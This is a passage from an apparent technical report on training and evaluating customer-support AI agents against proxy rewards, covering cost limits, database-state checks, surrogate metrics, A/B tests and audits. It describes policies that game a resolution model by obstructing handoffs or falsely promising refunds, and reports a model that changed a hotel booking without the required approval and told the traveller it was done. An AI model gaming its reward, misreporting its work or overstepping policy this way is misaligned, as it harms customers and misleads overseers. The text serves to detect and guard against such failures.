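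Whether a refresh works depends on what the resolution model can learn. In the earlier example about numbered steps, a straight line fitted to answers with one to four steps kept rising, so the policy kept adding steps. Suppose the company collects equally many outcomes for answers with eight and twelve steps and refits the line to all six lengths. The line now falls by about 0.012 per step. A policy trained on it would cut its answers to a single step, and the company records only 63.6% of one-step answers as resolved, compared with 69.6% of four-step answers. A more flexible model would fit the real peak at five steps. Engineers won't know beforehand whether their model is flexible enough, so they should check each refreshed model on answers from the next policy and expect to repeat the process.

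Refreshing narrows the prediction gap but can widen the recording gap. Suppose the old policy never discouraged customers from asking for a person. The resolution model is then unlikely to give high scores to answers that do. If the new policy gives a few such answers and the customers leave quietly, the company logs assumed resolutions, and the refreshed model learns to score those answers highly. It now predicts the logged outcomes more accurately, but the next policy will be more obstructive. A company should therefore audit the labels from each round before retraining on them, especially those for behaviour that has just become more common.

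### Putting a price on side effects

Recorded resolution leaves out many things a company cares about, such as what an answer costs and whether the AI got in the way of a handoff. Engineers can add limits on these directly. Let $J_R(\pi)$ be the policy's average reward, $J_C(\pi)$ its average cost and $\delta$ the highest acceptable cost. The aim is to maximise $J_R$ while keeping $J_C\le\delta$. A *Lagrange multiplier* $\lambda$ turns the limit into a penalty:

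$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\;\max_{\pi}\;J_R(\pi)-\lambda\big(J_C(\pi)-\delta\big)$$

$\lambda$ sets how much reward the policy loses for offering a voucher. If the penalty is 0.2, the policy learns to offer a voucher only where it raises the rest of the reward by more than 0.2. Training raises $\lambda$ when the policy spends more than the limit and lowers it when the policy spends less.

In *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), Gao, Zhang and colleagues at the Chinese delivery company Meituan trained support agents to handle disputes over late, damaged or missing food while limiting how often they offered vouchers. Their method, Cost-aware Multi-turn Policy Optimization (CMPO), is a version of GRPO. The main reward was a simulated customer's satisfaction, and a language model added credit for each turn that followed the service rules. They subtracted a penalty, $\lambda$, from the agent's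 reward whenever it offered a voucher, aiming for vouchers in fewer than 30% of conversations.

CMPO adjusts the price at each step $k$ according to the excess $e_k=J_{C,k}-\delta$:

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\mathrm{clip}\Big(\lambda_k+K_P\,e_k+K_I\sum_{j\le k} e_j+K_D\,(e_k-e_{k-1}),\;0,\;\lambda_{\max}\Big)$$

This is a *PID controller*, a standard engineering method for holding a temperature or speed near a target. The first correction responds to the current excess, the second to the excess accumulated so far, and the third to how fast the excess is changing. If the voucher rate is 45%, the excess is 0.15. With an illustrative $K_P$ of 0.2, the first correction raises the penalty by 0.03.

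On the harder of two test sets, the 14-billion-parameter agent trained this way scored 3.05 out of 5 for satisfaction and gave vouchers in 27.5% of conversations. The same model with supervised fine-tuning scored 2.15 and gave vouchers in 45.0%. GPT-4.1, an older general-purpose model without this training, scored 1.91 and gave them in 70.0%. The 7-billion-parameter agent slightly exceeded the voucher limit, at 30.8% on the hard set and 34.6% on the easy one, so the controller steers the voucher rate towards the limit but does not guarantee that it stays within it.

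The team also trained the smaller agent without parts of the method. With no penalty, the voucher rate was 38.8% and satisfaction was 2.60. A fixed penalty lowered the voucher rate to 24.6% but also lowered satisfaction to 2.52, while the full method scored 2.74 on satisfaction. A limit can't raise the highest satisfaction a policy could reach, because a policy without the limit could behave the same way. The full method's gain over the run with no penalty must therefore come from how training went, or from chance. The fixed penalty might also have done better at another strength. Since a simulated customer supplied the satisfaction scores, the results don't show how real customers would react.

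For a resolution model, the same method could limit unsupported claims, or the share of conversations in which a customer asks for a person and gets another answer instead. OlaMind uses a simpler version that deducts a fixed amount for each hallucination. These limits can narrow the recording gap because they count harms that recorded resolution does not include.

Limits on harms work only for harms that somebody has named and can detect, and a policy may switch to other harms, as Williams and colleagues' booking assistant did. A policy could also meet an average limit, such as keeping obstructed handoffs under 1% overall, while concentrating them on the customers least likely to complain.

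A limit on spending can also make a customer-support AI deny customers what they are owed. Suppose the company's rules entitle 45% of complaining customers to a voucher, but the limit allows vouchers for only 30%. The AI would have to refuse at least a third of the entitled customers, and training would teach it to refuse those who accept a refusal most readily. For such entitlements, the company should check whether each decision followed the rules instead of capping the total.

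### Checking the records instead

Some answers come with actions that leave a record, which a program can check without predicting anything. For example, if a customer asks for a refund and the rules allow it, the payment system should contain one refund, for the right amount, to the right account.

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, describe ThinkingBox, a Microsoft system that trains and tests agents this way. Each task has its own copy of a fictional company's databases, a written policy, a set of tools and a simulated customer. When the conversation ends, the software compares the databases with the state they should be in. The agent earns 1 if everything matches and 0 if anything is wrong, missing or extra:

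$$r=\prod_{i=1}^{m}c_i,\qquad c_i\in\{0,1\}$$

where each $c_i$ is one check. The agent can take any route to the correct state, so it doesn't have to imitate a model answer. The benchmark has 507 tasks in retail, hotel bookings, car insurance and two kinds of internal staff support.

The open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B passed 51.7% of its attempts before training and 60.8% after 50 steps of GRPO on other tasks. Its average was then higher than that of GPT-6 Astra (58.3%), a much stronger general model, but lower than that of Claude Opus 5 (66.5%). The improvement is clearest in one of the hotel tasks described in *ThinkingBox*, a post for Microsoft (Kundu and Milletari, 2026). A traveller asks to move from a suite to a cheaper room, which company policy allows only with a manager's prior approval. In 15 of 20 attempts, the untrained model made the change without approval, refunded the difference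 and told the traveller it was done. After training, it left the booking and payments unchanged in all 20 attempts. A resolution model trained on customer satisfaction might have rewarded the original behaviour.

Training mainly made the model more consistent. PyTorchKR's *ThinkingBox-Training 공개* (2026), a summary by a Korean developer community, reports that the number of tasks the model passed in all 20 attempts rose from 38 to 107, while the number it passed at least once fell from 453 to 446. Li and colleagues chose their 187 training tasks by first testing the model on each candidate and excluding those it nearly always passed or nearly always failed. If all eight attempts at a task still got the same score during training, GRPO had nothing to learn from, so the software replaced that task with another. The team also turned off the KL penalty for this run. This is easier to justify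 when the reward comes from an exact check than from a resolution model, because an exact check has fewer errors for the policy to exploit.

Among 79,853 failed attempts by 12 models, Li and colleagues found that 85% ended with a message that asked no further question. In 67% of all the failures, the agent had also changed some records and its last tool call had returned no explicit error. A trained resolution model would use less crude signals than these, but one that read only the conversation would probably still score many of these failures highly. The database comparison detected them because the records were wrong.

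The results come from invented companies and cooperative simulated customers who never misremember a detail or change their minds. The training tasks are also close to the test tasks. PyTorchKR points out that Microsoft's blog called the benchmark a test outside the training distribution, while the code's documentation described it as new tasks from the same domains. If the team picked the 50-step checkpoint by its benchmark score, the reported gain will also be slightly overstated.

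### Why a refund is easier to check than an explanation

A refund changes the database, and the company's rules determine what the change should be, but an explanation usually leaves the database unchanged. Suppose a customer asks whether cancelling early will cost her anything, and there is a $30 fee. The database is the same whether the policy tells her about the fee or falsely says there is none, so a check of its final state gives both answers the same reward and can't teach the policy to prefer the true one.

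A company can check a quoted fee against its policy documents. But an answer can get every fact right and still omit an exception that applies to the customer, or answer a narrower question than they asked, so someone has to judge what they needed to know. T-Tech's support agent has only read-only tools, so it cannot change a customer's records, and an exact check of the database would be useless for training it.

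ThinkingBox has a version of this weakness even in tasks where the database does change. In 477 of the 507 tasks, the reward does not depend on what the agent tells the customer. An agent could issue the right refund, state the wrong amount and still earn a reward of 1. In the other 30 tasks, a language model also checks whether the final message meets a yes-or-no requirement, such as keeping a hotel's confidential classification secret. Li and colleagues kept these checks rare because the model's mistakes would make the reward less reliable.

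A check of the final state is also no more reliable than the rules it applies. It can confirm that the AI issued the refund the policy allows, but not whether the bank paid it out or whether the customer would have preferred a replacement. ThinkingBox leaves out tasks with several defensible outcomes, but real support desks have to handle them.

### Inferring the state with a language model

Building a realistic test database is slow. Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward*, cite an earlier benchmark that took 14 months and about 100,000 lines of code. Their method at PayPal, Proxy State-Based Evaluation, doesn't need such a database. Engineers write a scenario with the customer's goal, the account facts, the expected final state and the agent's expected behaviour. Language models then play the customer and the tools. Another language model reads the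 conversation and tool calls and infers what the database would now contain, and a judge compares this with the scenario.

People checked 50 of the inferred states and found 92% correct. The state tracker rereads the whole conversation each time, so an early mistake doesn't necessarily carry over into later states. In 82.7% of 50 conversations, two experts and the judge all agreed on whether the agent had completed the goal. That is respectable for a benchmark, but errors at this rate could greatly affect a policy trained on them.

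Chuang and colleagues haven't tested the method under that kind of pressure. They used the successful conversations for supervised fine-tuning. Training the model on its own conversations raised its completion rate only from 65.6% to 67.1%, while training it on GPT-5's conversations raised the rate to 77.3%, so most of the benefit came from imitating a stronger model.

The measured rates also depend on the judge. With a judge from another model family, the untrained model's completion rate dropped to 53.8%, but the version fine-tuned on GPT-5's conversations still scored far higher.

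An inferred state is therefore also a proxy. The tracker should be harder to mislead than a resolution model that sees only the answer, since it can use the tool calls and a written description of success. But a policy trained against it for long enough might find phrases that make it infer a refund that no tool issued. If the real system returns a confirmation for each action, engineers can prevent this by having a program read the confirmations and using the language model only for the rest. The judge can also compare an explanation with the scenario's expected behaviour, which an exact database check can't do, but then the reward depends on its judgement and on what the scenario's writer thought to include.

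### Which safeguards catch which failures

A company can combine these methods. For example, it can check refunds exactly, use an ensemble for explanations, and limit obstructed handoffs in both cases. The table shows what each method does not cover.

| Safeguard | Gap it addresses | Failures it can catch | Failures it can't catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Prediction | Answers very unlike the starting model's | Small changes of wording that the predictor overrates |
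| Early stopping | Whichever gap the held-out measure covers | A general decline in that measure | Harm to a small group, or bad habits learned before the stop |
| Ensemble, mean | Prediction | Random errors that cancel out | One member's very large error, or errors all members share |
| Ensemble, minimum or disagreement penalty | Prediction | An answer that only some members overrate | Errors all members share, including those from wrong labels |
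| Retrained predictor | Prediction | Overrated answers that the new policy has given to customers | Unsolved issues that the company records as resolved |
| Reward with a cost limit | Recording, for the costs it includes | Excessive vouchers or obstructed handoffs, if the company can detect them | Tactics nobody listed, or harm concentrated on a few customers |
| Exact database state | Both, for tasks that change records | A refund the AI promised but never issued, or a change made without approval | False or incomplete explanations |
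| Inferred database state | Both, as far as the inference is correct | The same failures, without a test database | Wording that misleads the tracker or the judge |

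## Testing the predicted score against real outcomes

No training safeguard catches every failure, so a company still has to find out whether its new policy solves more issues than the old one. A rise in predicted resolution isn't enough to show that it does, even if the resolution model is right most of the time.

### When a good predictor favours the worse policy

Suppose a company gives two policies 1,000 conversations each and counts a conversation as "predicted resolved" if the resolution model scores it at 0.5 or higher. Later it checks every customer's account to see whether the problem is gone.

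| | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted resolved | 700 | 800 |
| Solved issues among these | 630 (90%) | 600 (75%) |
| Predicted unresolved | 300 | 200 |
| Solved issues among these | 30 (10%) | 20 (10%) |
| Solved issues in total | 660 | 620 |

The predictions are informative under both policies, with a correlation with the outcome of 0.77 under the old policy and 0.54 under the new one. Yet the model predicts 100 more resolved conversations under the new policy than under the old one, even though 40 fewer issues were solved.

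If positive predictions had stayed 90% accurate, the extra 100 would have meant 80 more solved issues. But their accuracy fell to 75%, which meant 120 fewer solved issues than at 90%, for a net loss of 40. At 80% accuracy, the total would have stayed the same. A correlation within one policy can't reveal this drop, because it doesn't compare how accurate the same prediction is under two policies.

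Medical researchers face this problem too, because they often use a *surrogate*, an early measurement that stands in for a later outcome. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug that reduced ventricular arrhythmias, a heart-rhythm disorder associated with cardiac death. Regulators approved the drug on that basis, but later trials found that it increased the risk of cardiac death. In a *surrogate paradox* like this one, a treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, but the treatment still makes the outcome worse.

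In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter standard than correlation. As *Informed decision-making* explains, he wanted a test for an effect on the surrogate to be a valid test for an effect on the true outcome. His key criterion is that, once we know the surrogate, knowing which treatment someone received tells us nothing more about their outcome. For a support AI, with $A$ for the policy that answered, this means

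$$\Pr(S=1\mid \hat p,\,A)=\Pr(S=1\mid \hat p)$$

In the example, a positive prediction means a 90% chance of a solved issue under one policy and 75% under the other, so Prentice's criterion is not met. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the criterion very high and probably unrealistic, and *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* describes it as important in concept but of limited practical use. A policy trained on predicted resolution is especially likely to fail the criterion, because training favours answers that the resolution model overrates, so a score of 0.9 corresponds to a lower chance of a solved issue than it did before training.

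### Estimating a slow outcome from faster ones

Economists have a similar problem when they want to know how a programme will affect earnings years from now. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, propose combining several early outcomes into a prediction of the long-term outcome. They fit the prediction on older data that contain both, then apply it to an experiment where only the early outcomes are known. The difference in average prediction between the treated and untreated groups is the estimated long-term effect.

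"The Surrogate Index" tested its method on a Californian job-training programme with nine years of follow-up at four sites. It withheld Riverside's long-term outcomes and fitted the index on the other three sites. Employment in the first six quarters was enough to estimate the programme's long-term effect on employment, with a standard error 35% smaller than when the effect was measured directly.

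But nobody had designed the training programme to raise the index. In the example above, an index fitted to the old policy would give each positive prediction a value of 0.9 and each negative one 0.1. The estimate for the new policy would then be 74% of issues solved, when the true figure is 62%.

Athey and colleagues describe a failure that resembles what a trained policy might do. Clicks predict purchases while a company runs only informative advertisements. If it switches to clickbait, people will click without wanting the product, and an index based on clicks will overestimate sales. Adding a second measure, such as time spent on the website, would reduce the error. A support team could likewise combine predicted resolution with repeat contact and requests to speak to a person.

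The index assumes that nothing hidden determined who received the treatment, that Prentice's criterion holds, and that the relationship in the older data also holds in the experiment. Random assignment satisfies the first assumption. Athey and colleagues prove that the assumptions together have no testable consequences unless researchers observe the late outcome in the experiment, so a company can't use old logs, however many it has, to validate predicted resolution for a new policy.

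Another problem is that hidden causes can affect both the predicted score and the real outcome, as *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains for engagement on digital platforms. In customer support, one such cause is how hard the issue is, since easy issues tend to score well and end well whatever the answer.

Past experiments avoid some of this confounding. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) describes how to use a company's earlier A/B tests to build a weighted combination of short-term measures. For a support team, each past release would give one data point, pairing the change in predicted resolution with the change in solved issues.

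But a simple regression on those pairs would be misleading. If one version happens to get easier customers, its predicted scores and its solved issues both go up, so the two would look related even if every version were identical. In *Evaluating for the Long Term*, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) recommend splitting each experiment's customers at random, then measuring the proxy in one half and the outcome in the other. They also warn that a company needs at least as many long experiments as there are measures in the combination, and that few companies have that many.

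Their paper, which draws on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, also contains the best evidence that proxies usually work. Participants agreed that short-run and long-run effects rarely have opposite signs. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) examined this at Netflix, and Sigerson and colleagues report that launch decisions made after two weeks would have matched those made after two months in 95% of the experiments.

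The exceptions resemble customer support, though. When Bing deliberately made its search results less relevant, users at first put more effort into refining their queries, then gradually lost confidence and came back less often. The experts also described "metric gaming", in which a team finds that users who are active on day 7 are often still active on day 60, so it sends everyone a notification on day 7. The notification increases day-7 activity but makes it a worse predictor of day-60 activity. Reinforcement learning on predicted resolution automatically searches for similar ways to raise the score, so the 95% from Netflix is probably too optimistic for it.

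*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) chose actions by their effect on a surrogate index for 18-month revenue and later compared them with real outcomes. After the first month, effects estimated with the index were indistinguishable from effects on realised revenue. Policies trained on raw revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably beat the status quo, so a carefully built index can be a much better target than a short-term measure. But choosing which customers to target leaves far less room to exploit the index's errors than writing free text does.

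### T-Tech's offline scores and live results

The support study with the most complete published comparison of offline scores and live outcomes is T-Tech's. Stoianov and colleagues rewarded their agent for claims that the evidence supports. Leaving out a few special cases, the reward was

$$r=\min\big(1,\;p\,(0.3+0.7c)+0.2\,pq\big)\;w_{\text{rule}}\;w_{\text{traj}}$$

Here $p$ measures how well the documents and records the AI agent retrieved support the claims in its answer. Coverage, $c$, measures how many of the human agent's verified points the answer includes, and is capped if the answer misses what the customer needed. The term $q$ is the share of the relevant help sections that the AI agent looked up. The last two factors reduce the reward when the AI agent breaks service rules or its output is too long or malformed.

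An answer with precision 0.9 that covers half the human agent's points gets a reward of 0.77 before penalties if the AI has looked up every relevant section. An answer that covers every point but has a precision of only 0.5 gets 0.60. The constant 0.3 gives some credit to a well-supported answer that makes none of the human agent's points. An earlier formula gave such answers only a small bonus for retrieval, and replacing it lowered the hallucination rate from 17.2% to 12.3%.

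To train the template-matching version, called "style", the team sorted past conversations into 15 kinds of scenario and gave each scenario a template for an ideal reply. The reward for this version replaced coverage with a blend of two scores, weighted 70% for following the template and 30% for meeting the customer's need.

Two offline measures then favoured the style version over the final one. The style version won 74.2% of side-by-side comparisons, excluding ties (95% confidence interval 69.9% to 78.5%). When the judge scored answers one at a time for conformity to the template, the style version averaged 0.494 and the final version 0.389. The team had checked the side-by-side judge on 1,500 pairs of answers, each rated by three people, and found reasonable agreement (Cohen's kappa of 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

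With live customers, the final version did better. Other offline measures would not have predicted the live ranking either:

| Version | Hallucination rate, offline | Met customer's need, offline | Gave a text answer, offline | Closed without an operator, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 17.5% | 86.0% | 71.7% | 85.2% |
| Final | 8.6% | 71.5% | 88.9% | 84.4% |
| Supervised | 13.6% | 80.4% | 60.2% | 82.2% |
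| Style | 23.5% | 72.4% | 78.2% | 78.6% |

None of the three offline columns ranks the versions in the same order as the live column, but the hallucination rate correctly ranks the style version last. The gap between the top two live results is small enough to be due to chance.

The judges that favoured the style version measured how closely responses matched operators' answers. Neither was a resolution model, so we can't use the result to estimate how often resolution models choose the wrong policy. Even T-Tech's live ranking was based on closure rather than solved issues.

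T-Tech then tested the final version against its older bot, which followed a hand-built tree of scenarios. The test lasted eight days and covered about 17,600 conversations per version.

| | Older bot | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Closed without an operator | 63.3% | 80.8% |
| Repeat contact within 24 hours | 25.6% | 21.9% |
| Repeat contact within 48 hours | 34.1% | 28.9% |
| Repeat contact within five days | 42.7% | 39.8% |
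| Customer asked for an operator | 11.8% | 11.7% |
| Negative ratings | 18.8% | 20.4% |
| At least one error, in expert review | 25.9% | 9.3% |

This is good evidence of a real improvement. If the new agent had mostly been closing conversations without solving customers' problems, repeat contact should have risen along with closures, but it fell. Experts separately reviewed 722 conversation segments and found critical errors in 0.7% of them (95% interval 0.3% to 1.6%), well under T-Tech's limit of 5%.

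The advantage in repeat contact shrank from 5.2 points at 48 hours to 2.9 at five days, so some repeat contacts may have been delayed rather than prevented. Negative ratings rose by 1.6 points, which was not statistically significant. However, only about one conversation in ten had a rating, so the data are compatible with anything from a slight fall to a rise of roughly four points.

After launch, weekly average closure ranged from 84.4% to 87.8%, but the average rating was about 4.1 out of 5, compared with 4.4 during the test. Experts found errors in 12.1% of the consultations they reviewed. Stoianov and colleagues caution against comparing these figures with the test, because the mix of customers may have changed. Without a group of customers still using the older bot, they couldn't tell whether any difference came from the customers or the bot itself.

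The study covers one company, one language, one subject and an agent with read-only tools. The offline benchmark scored a single reply to requests that the older bot had failed to handle. Repeatedly using it to choose between versions may also have inflated its results. The product test compared whole systems, so it can't show how much of the difference came from reinforcement learning and how much from better documents and tools. One new tool, which searched for missing applications, could account for at most 2 of the 17.5 points. Eight days of testing and five weeks of monitoring also show little about how the agent will perform when products or rules change.

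### Assigning customers and matching response times

Fin's Fergal Reid gave the clearest public account of a company using the whole method when he spoke to Bronsdon on the podcast Chain of Thought. He said Intercom had built a resolution model to stand in for users' real reactions and used it in reinforcement learning, alongside language-model judges and preferences about length and formatting. He didn't say which models the company trained this way. At the time, Fin still used Anthropic's Claude to write its answers, so the interview doesn't show how Intercom trained Apex.

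Reid's team at Intercom tests each new model on live customers instead of relying on the resolution model to approve a release. The team checks that assumed resolutions go up and confirmed resolutions don't go down. Reid expects the ratio between them to stay roughly constant, and wants to avoid building "a deflection machine" that gets rid of customers without helping them.

The ratio of assumed to confirmed resolutions can show that a policy is making more people give up, but it can miss a policy that misleads them. Suppose 1,000 conversations produce 520 assumed and 180 confirmed resolutions, a ratio of 2.9. If a new policy wears 80 more people down until they leave, the counts become 600 and 180, and the ratio rises to 3.3. If the policy instead falsely tells more people that their refund is on its way, some will thank it and others will leave satisfied. Both counts could then rise, to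 580 and 200, leaving the ratio at 2.9. Han and colleagues' live tests at Meta had a similar limitation, because their main outcome was the same reaction that the reward model predicted.

A stronger test starts by randomly assigning customers, rather than conversations, to the two policies. If a customer gets a false promise from the old policy on Monday and complains to the new one on Thursday, it's unclear which policy caused the repeat contact. When each customer stays with one policy, every later chat, call and cancellation can be attributed to that policy.

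The main outcome must also be defined for every customer in the test. Chen (2026), in *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, warns against measures such as average order value, which are defined only for people who bought something. The equivalent mistake in support is to divide resolutions by the number of conversations the AI chose to answer. Suppose the old policy answers 900 of 1,000 customers and resolves 630 cases, a rate of 70%. A new policy that answers only the 700 easiest cases and resolves 525 has a rate of 75%, although it helps 105 fewer people. Satisfaction ratings have the same weakness, because the policy affects which customers leave one.

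Response times also matter, because Reid found that slower answers raise the resolution rate. They also raise the rate of confirmed resolutions, which is surprising because impatience would explain why more customers leave without replying, but not why more of them say thanks.

To remove this effect, engineers can delay the faster policy's replies so that both policies have the same spread of response times. They can learn more by also randomising the delay. The figures below are invented because Reid did not say how large the effect was.

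| Recorded resolution | 4-second delay | 9-second delay |
|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 70.0% | 71.5% |
| New policy | 70.5% | 72.0% |

If the old policy normally takes four seconds to reply and the new one takes nine, an ordinary A/B test would show a gain of two points, but the gain is half a point when both policies have the same delay.

Randomised delays also provide an easy test of the recording gap. Waiting five more seconds doesn't change what the answer says, so it shouldn't fix many more problems. If recorded resolutions rise by 1.5 points anyway, that suggests how easily the recorded rate can rise without better answers. The test isn't perfect, because people who trust an answer more may be more willing to try its instructions.

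A company should track repeat contact across every channel and for longer than its recording window. The total number of handoffs is less informative than what happens after a customer asks for a person. In T-Tech's test, requests for a person were almost unchanged while closures rose by 17.5 points, so the new agent doesn't seem to have discouraged customers from asking. A company should also measure how many of the customers who asked for a person reached one, and how many messages it took.

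### Auditing a random sample

Counting repeat contacts and handoffs still misses customers who give up for good. Finding them requires checking payment records and account settings to see whether the problem is gone, and asking customers directly when those aren't enough.

The company should draw the sample at random from everyone in the test, including those who never replied. If it audits only complaints, or only conversations with a rating, it will miss most silent failures. It can sample risky groups, such as people asking about refunds, more heavily, as long as it weights the results to match each group's true share of the test. Otherwise, an audit of 500 customers would include only about ten from a vulnerable group that makes up 2% of the test, too few to show how the policy treats them.

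T-Tech's expert review is a good model for much of this. The company drew conversations at random, mixed the versions together and didn't tell the reviewers which was which. An error category counted only if at least three of five reviewers chose it. But the reviewers judged the quality of the advice, and they weren't asked to check later whether the customer's bonus had arrived.

Human reviewers also make mistakes. When Stoianov and colleagues compared one of their judge models with human labels on 1,025 answers, they found that the annotation software had corrupted some currency symbols. In 139 of the answers, reviewers had flagged errors that the agent never made. They also found 103 serious errors that the judge model had missed, so replacing the reviewers with a model would not have solved the problem.

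### Rechecking calibration after each update

An audit also shows whether a given score from the resolution model still corresponds to the same average outcome as before. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, describe such an audit for language-model judges. They fit a function $f$ that converts scores into expected outcomes, using a small sample with outcome labels, which are harder to collect than scores. For each new policy, they label another small sample and test whether the average error, $\mathbb{E}[S-f(\hat p)]$ in the notation used here, is zero. If it isn't, they refit the function or decline to report an absolute outcome level for that policy.

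The evaluation covered 4,961 prompts and five policies. With expensive labels for 5% of the data, the routine ranked pairs of policies correctly 99% of the time. In 50 runs, confidence intervals calculated from the raw judge scores never contained the true value. The conversion learned on the base policy also worked for three of the others, but it overrated a deliberately unhelpful one by 0.31, which the test detected. However, the expensive labels came from another language model, GPT-5, and the deliberately unhelpful policy was easy to detect. A policy that has learned to exploit a resolution model could be overrated by much less and still be worse than its predecessor.

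In the example at the start of this section, $f$ would be 0.9 for positive predictions and 0.1 for negative ones, and the average error under the new policy would be −12 points. An audit of 200 conversations would almost certainly detect an error that large. The company would need to audit about 2,100 conversations to detect an error of 2 points with 80% probability.

Passing such a test isn't enough, because an error large enough to ruin a conclusion can be too small to detect in the available data. Chen compared methods on an email-marketing experiment with 64,000 customers, hiding most of the purchases and estimating the effect from website visits. The surrogate index was off by about 25%, and its 95% intervals contained the true effect only 7.2% of the time. A check designed to detect the problem raised a warning in only 11% of trials, though it did detect a similar violation in an advertising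 experiment with 14 million users.

Chen recommends using the labelled sample to correct the estimate, whether or not a check raises a warning. This approach is called *prediction-powered inference*. In its simplest form, the company averages the converted predictions over all $N$ conversations and adds the average error from the $n$ it audited:

$$\widehat{\Pr}(S=1)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}f(\hat p_i)+\frac1n\sum_{i\in\text{audit}}\big(S_i-f(\hat p_i)\big)$$

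For the new policy in the example, this gives 74% − 12 points = 62%, which is correct apart from sampling error. The estimate is right on average even if the predictions are badly wrong, provided that the audit is random and its labels are accurate. Better predictions make the estimate more precise. To detect the example's four-point fall with 80% probability, the company would need to audit about 2,260 conversations per policy without the predictions and 1,280 with them.

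The method works poorly when the outcome is rare. In one of Chen's tests with few purchases, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 85% of the time. Critical errors are also rare, as T-Tech's 0.7% corresponds to five segments. Intervals designed for small counts are safer for these errors.

### How large the test must be, and when it ends

The number of customers needed depends mostly on the size of the change the company wants to detect. For two rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the standard formula for each policy is

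$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

where 1.96 sets a 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none, and 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For a rise from 66% to 68%, the bracket is 0.442 and the result is about 8,700 per policy.

The formula assumes that every conversation is independent, but some customers write in several times. T-Tech accounted for this by resampling whole customers, and its interval for the change in closures was about 30% wider than the formula implies. At that width, about 1.7 times as many conversations are needed to reach the precision the formula predicts.

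| Change from 66% | Conversations per policy, if independent | With T-Tech's adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,350 | 2,300 |
| 2 points | 8,700 | 15,000 |
| 1 point | 35,000 | 59,000 |
| 0.1 points | 3.5 million | 6 million |

Detecting a change half as large takes roughly four times as many interactions. Reid says his team cares about changes of a tenth of a point, and that its switch from GPT to Claude involved a test with several million interactions, about as many as the last row requires. Few companies have that much traffic.

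Even in a test sized to detect a two-point change, auditing every conversation would be impractical, because 17,400 audits at ten minutes each would take 2,900 hours. A company can instead track recorded resolutions, repeat contact and handoffs for all customers, and audit a smaller sample to look for a large fall in solved issues. It should then report the range of changes that the audit can't rule out, since 300 audits could show "no significant difference" even if a policy lowered the share of issues solved by ten percentage points.

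Engineers should write down the main outcome, the sample size and the end date before the test starts. If they check the results five times at even intervals and stop as soon as one is significant at the 5% level, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 14%. Chen therefore assumes a single review date fixed in advance, and points to other methods for teams that want to monitor results continuously. For safety, the plan should also state how many critical errors would end the test immediately.

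The company should wait to analyze the results until the follow-up period has ended for every customer. In an eight-day test with a five-day window for repeat contact, only customers from the first three days have complete results on day eight, and they may differ from later customers, for example if a billing run falls at the end of the week. The company should wait until day 13, or much longer for a refund that takes ten working days. It can also keep a small random group on the old policy for some months after launch to find out whether a change in ratings, like the one T-Tech saw, comes from the policy or from the customers.
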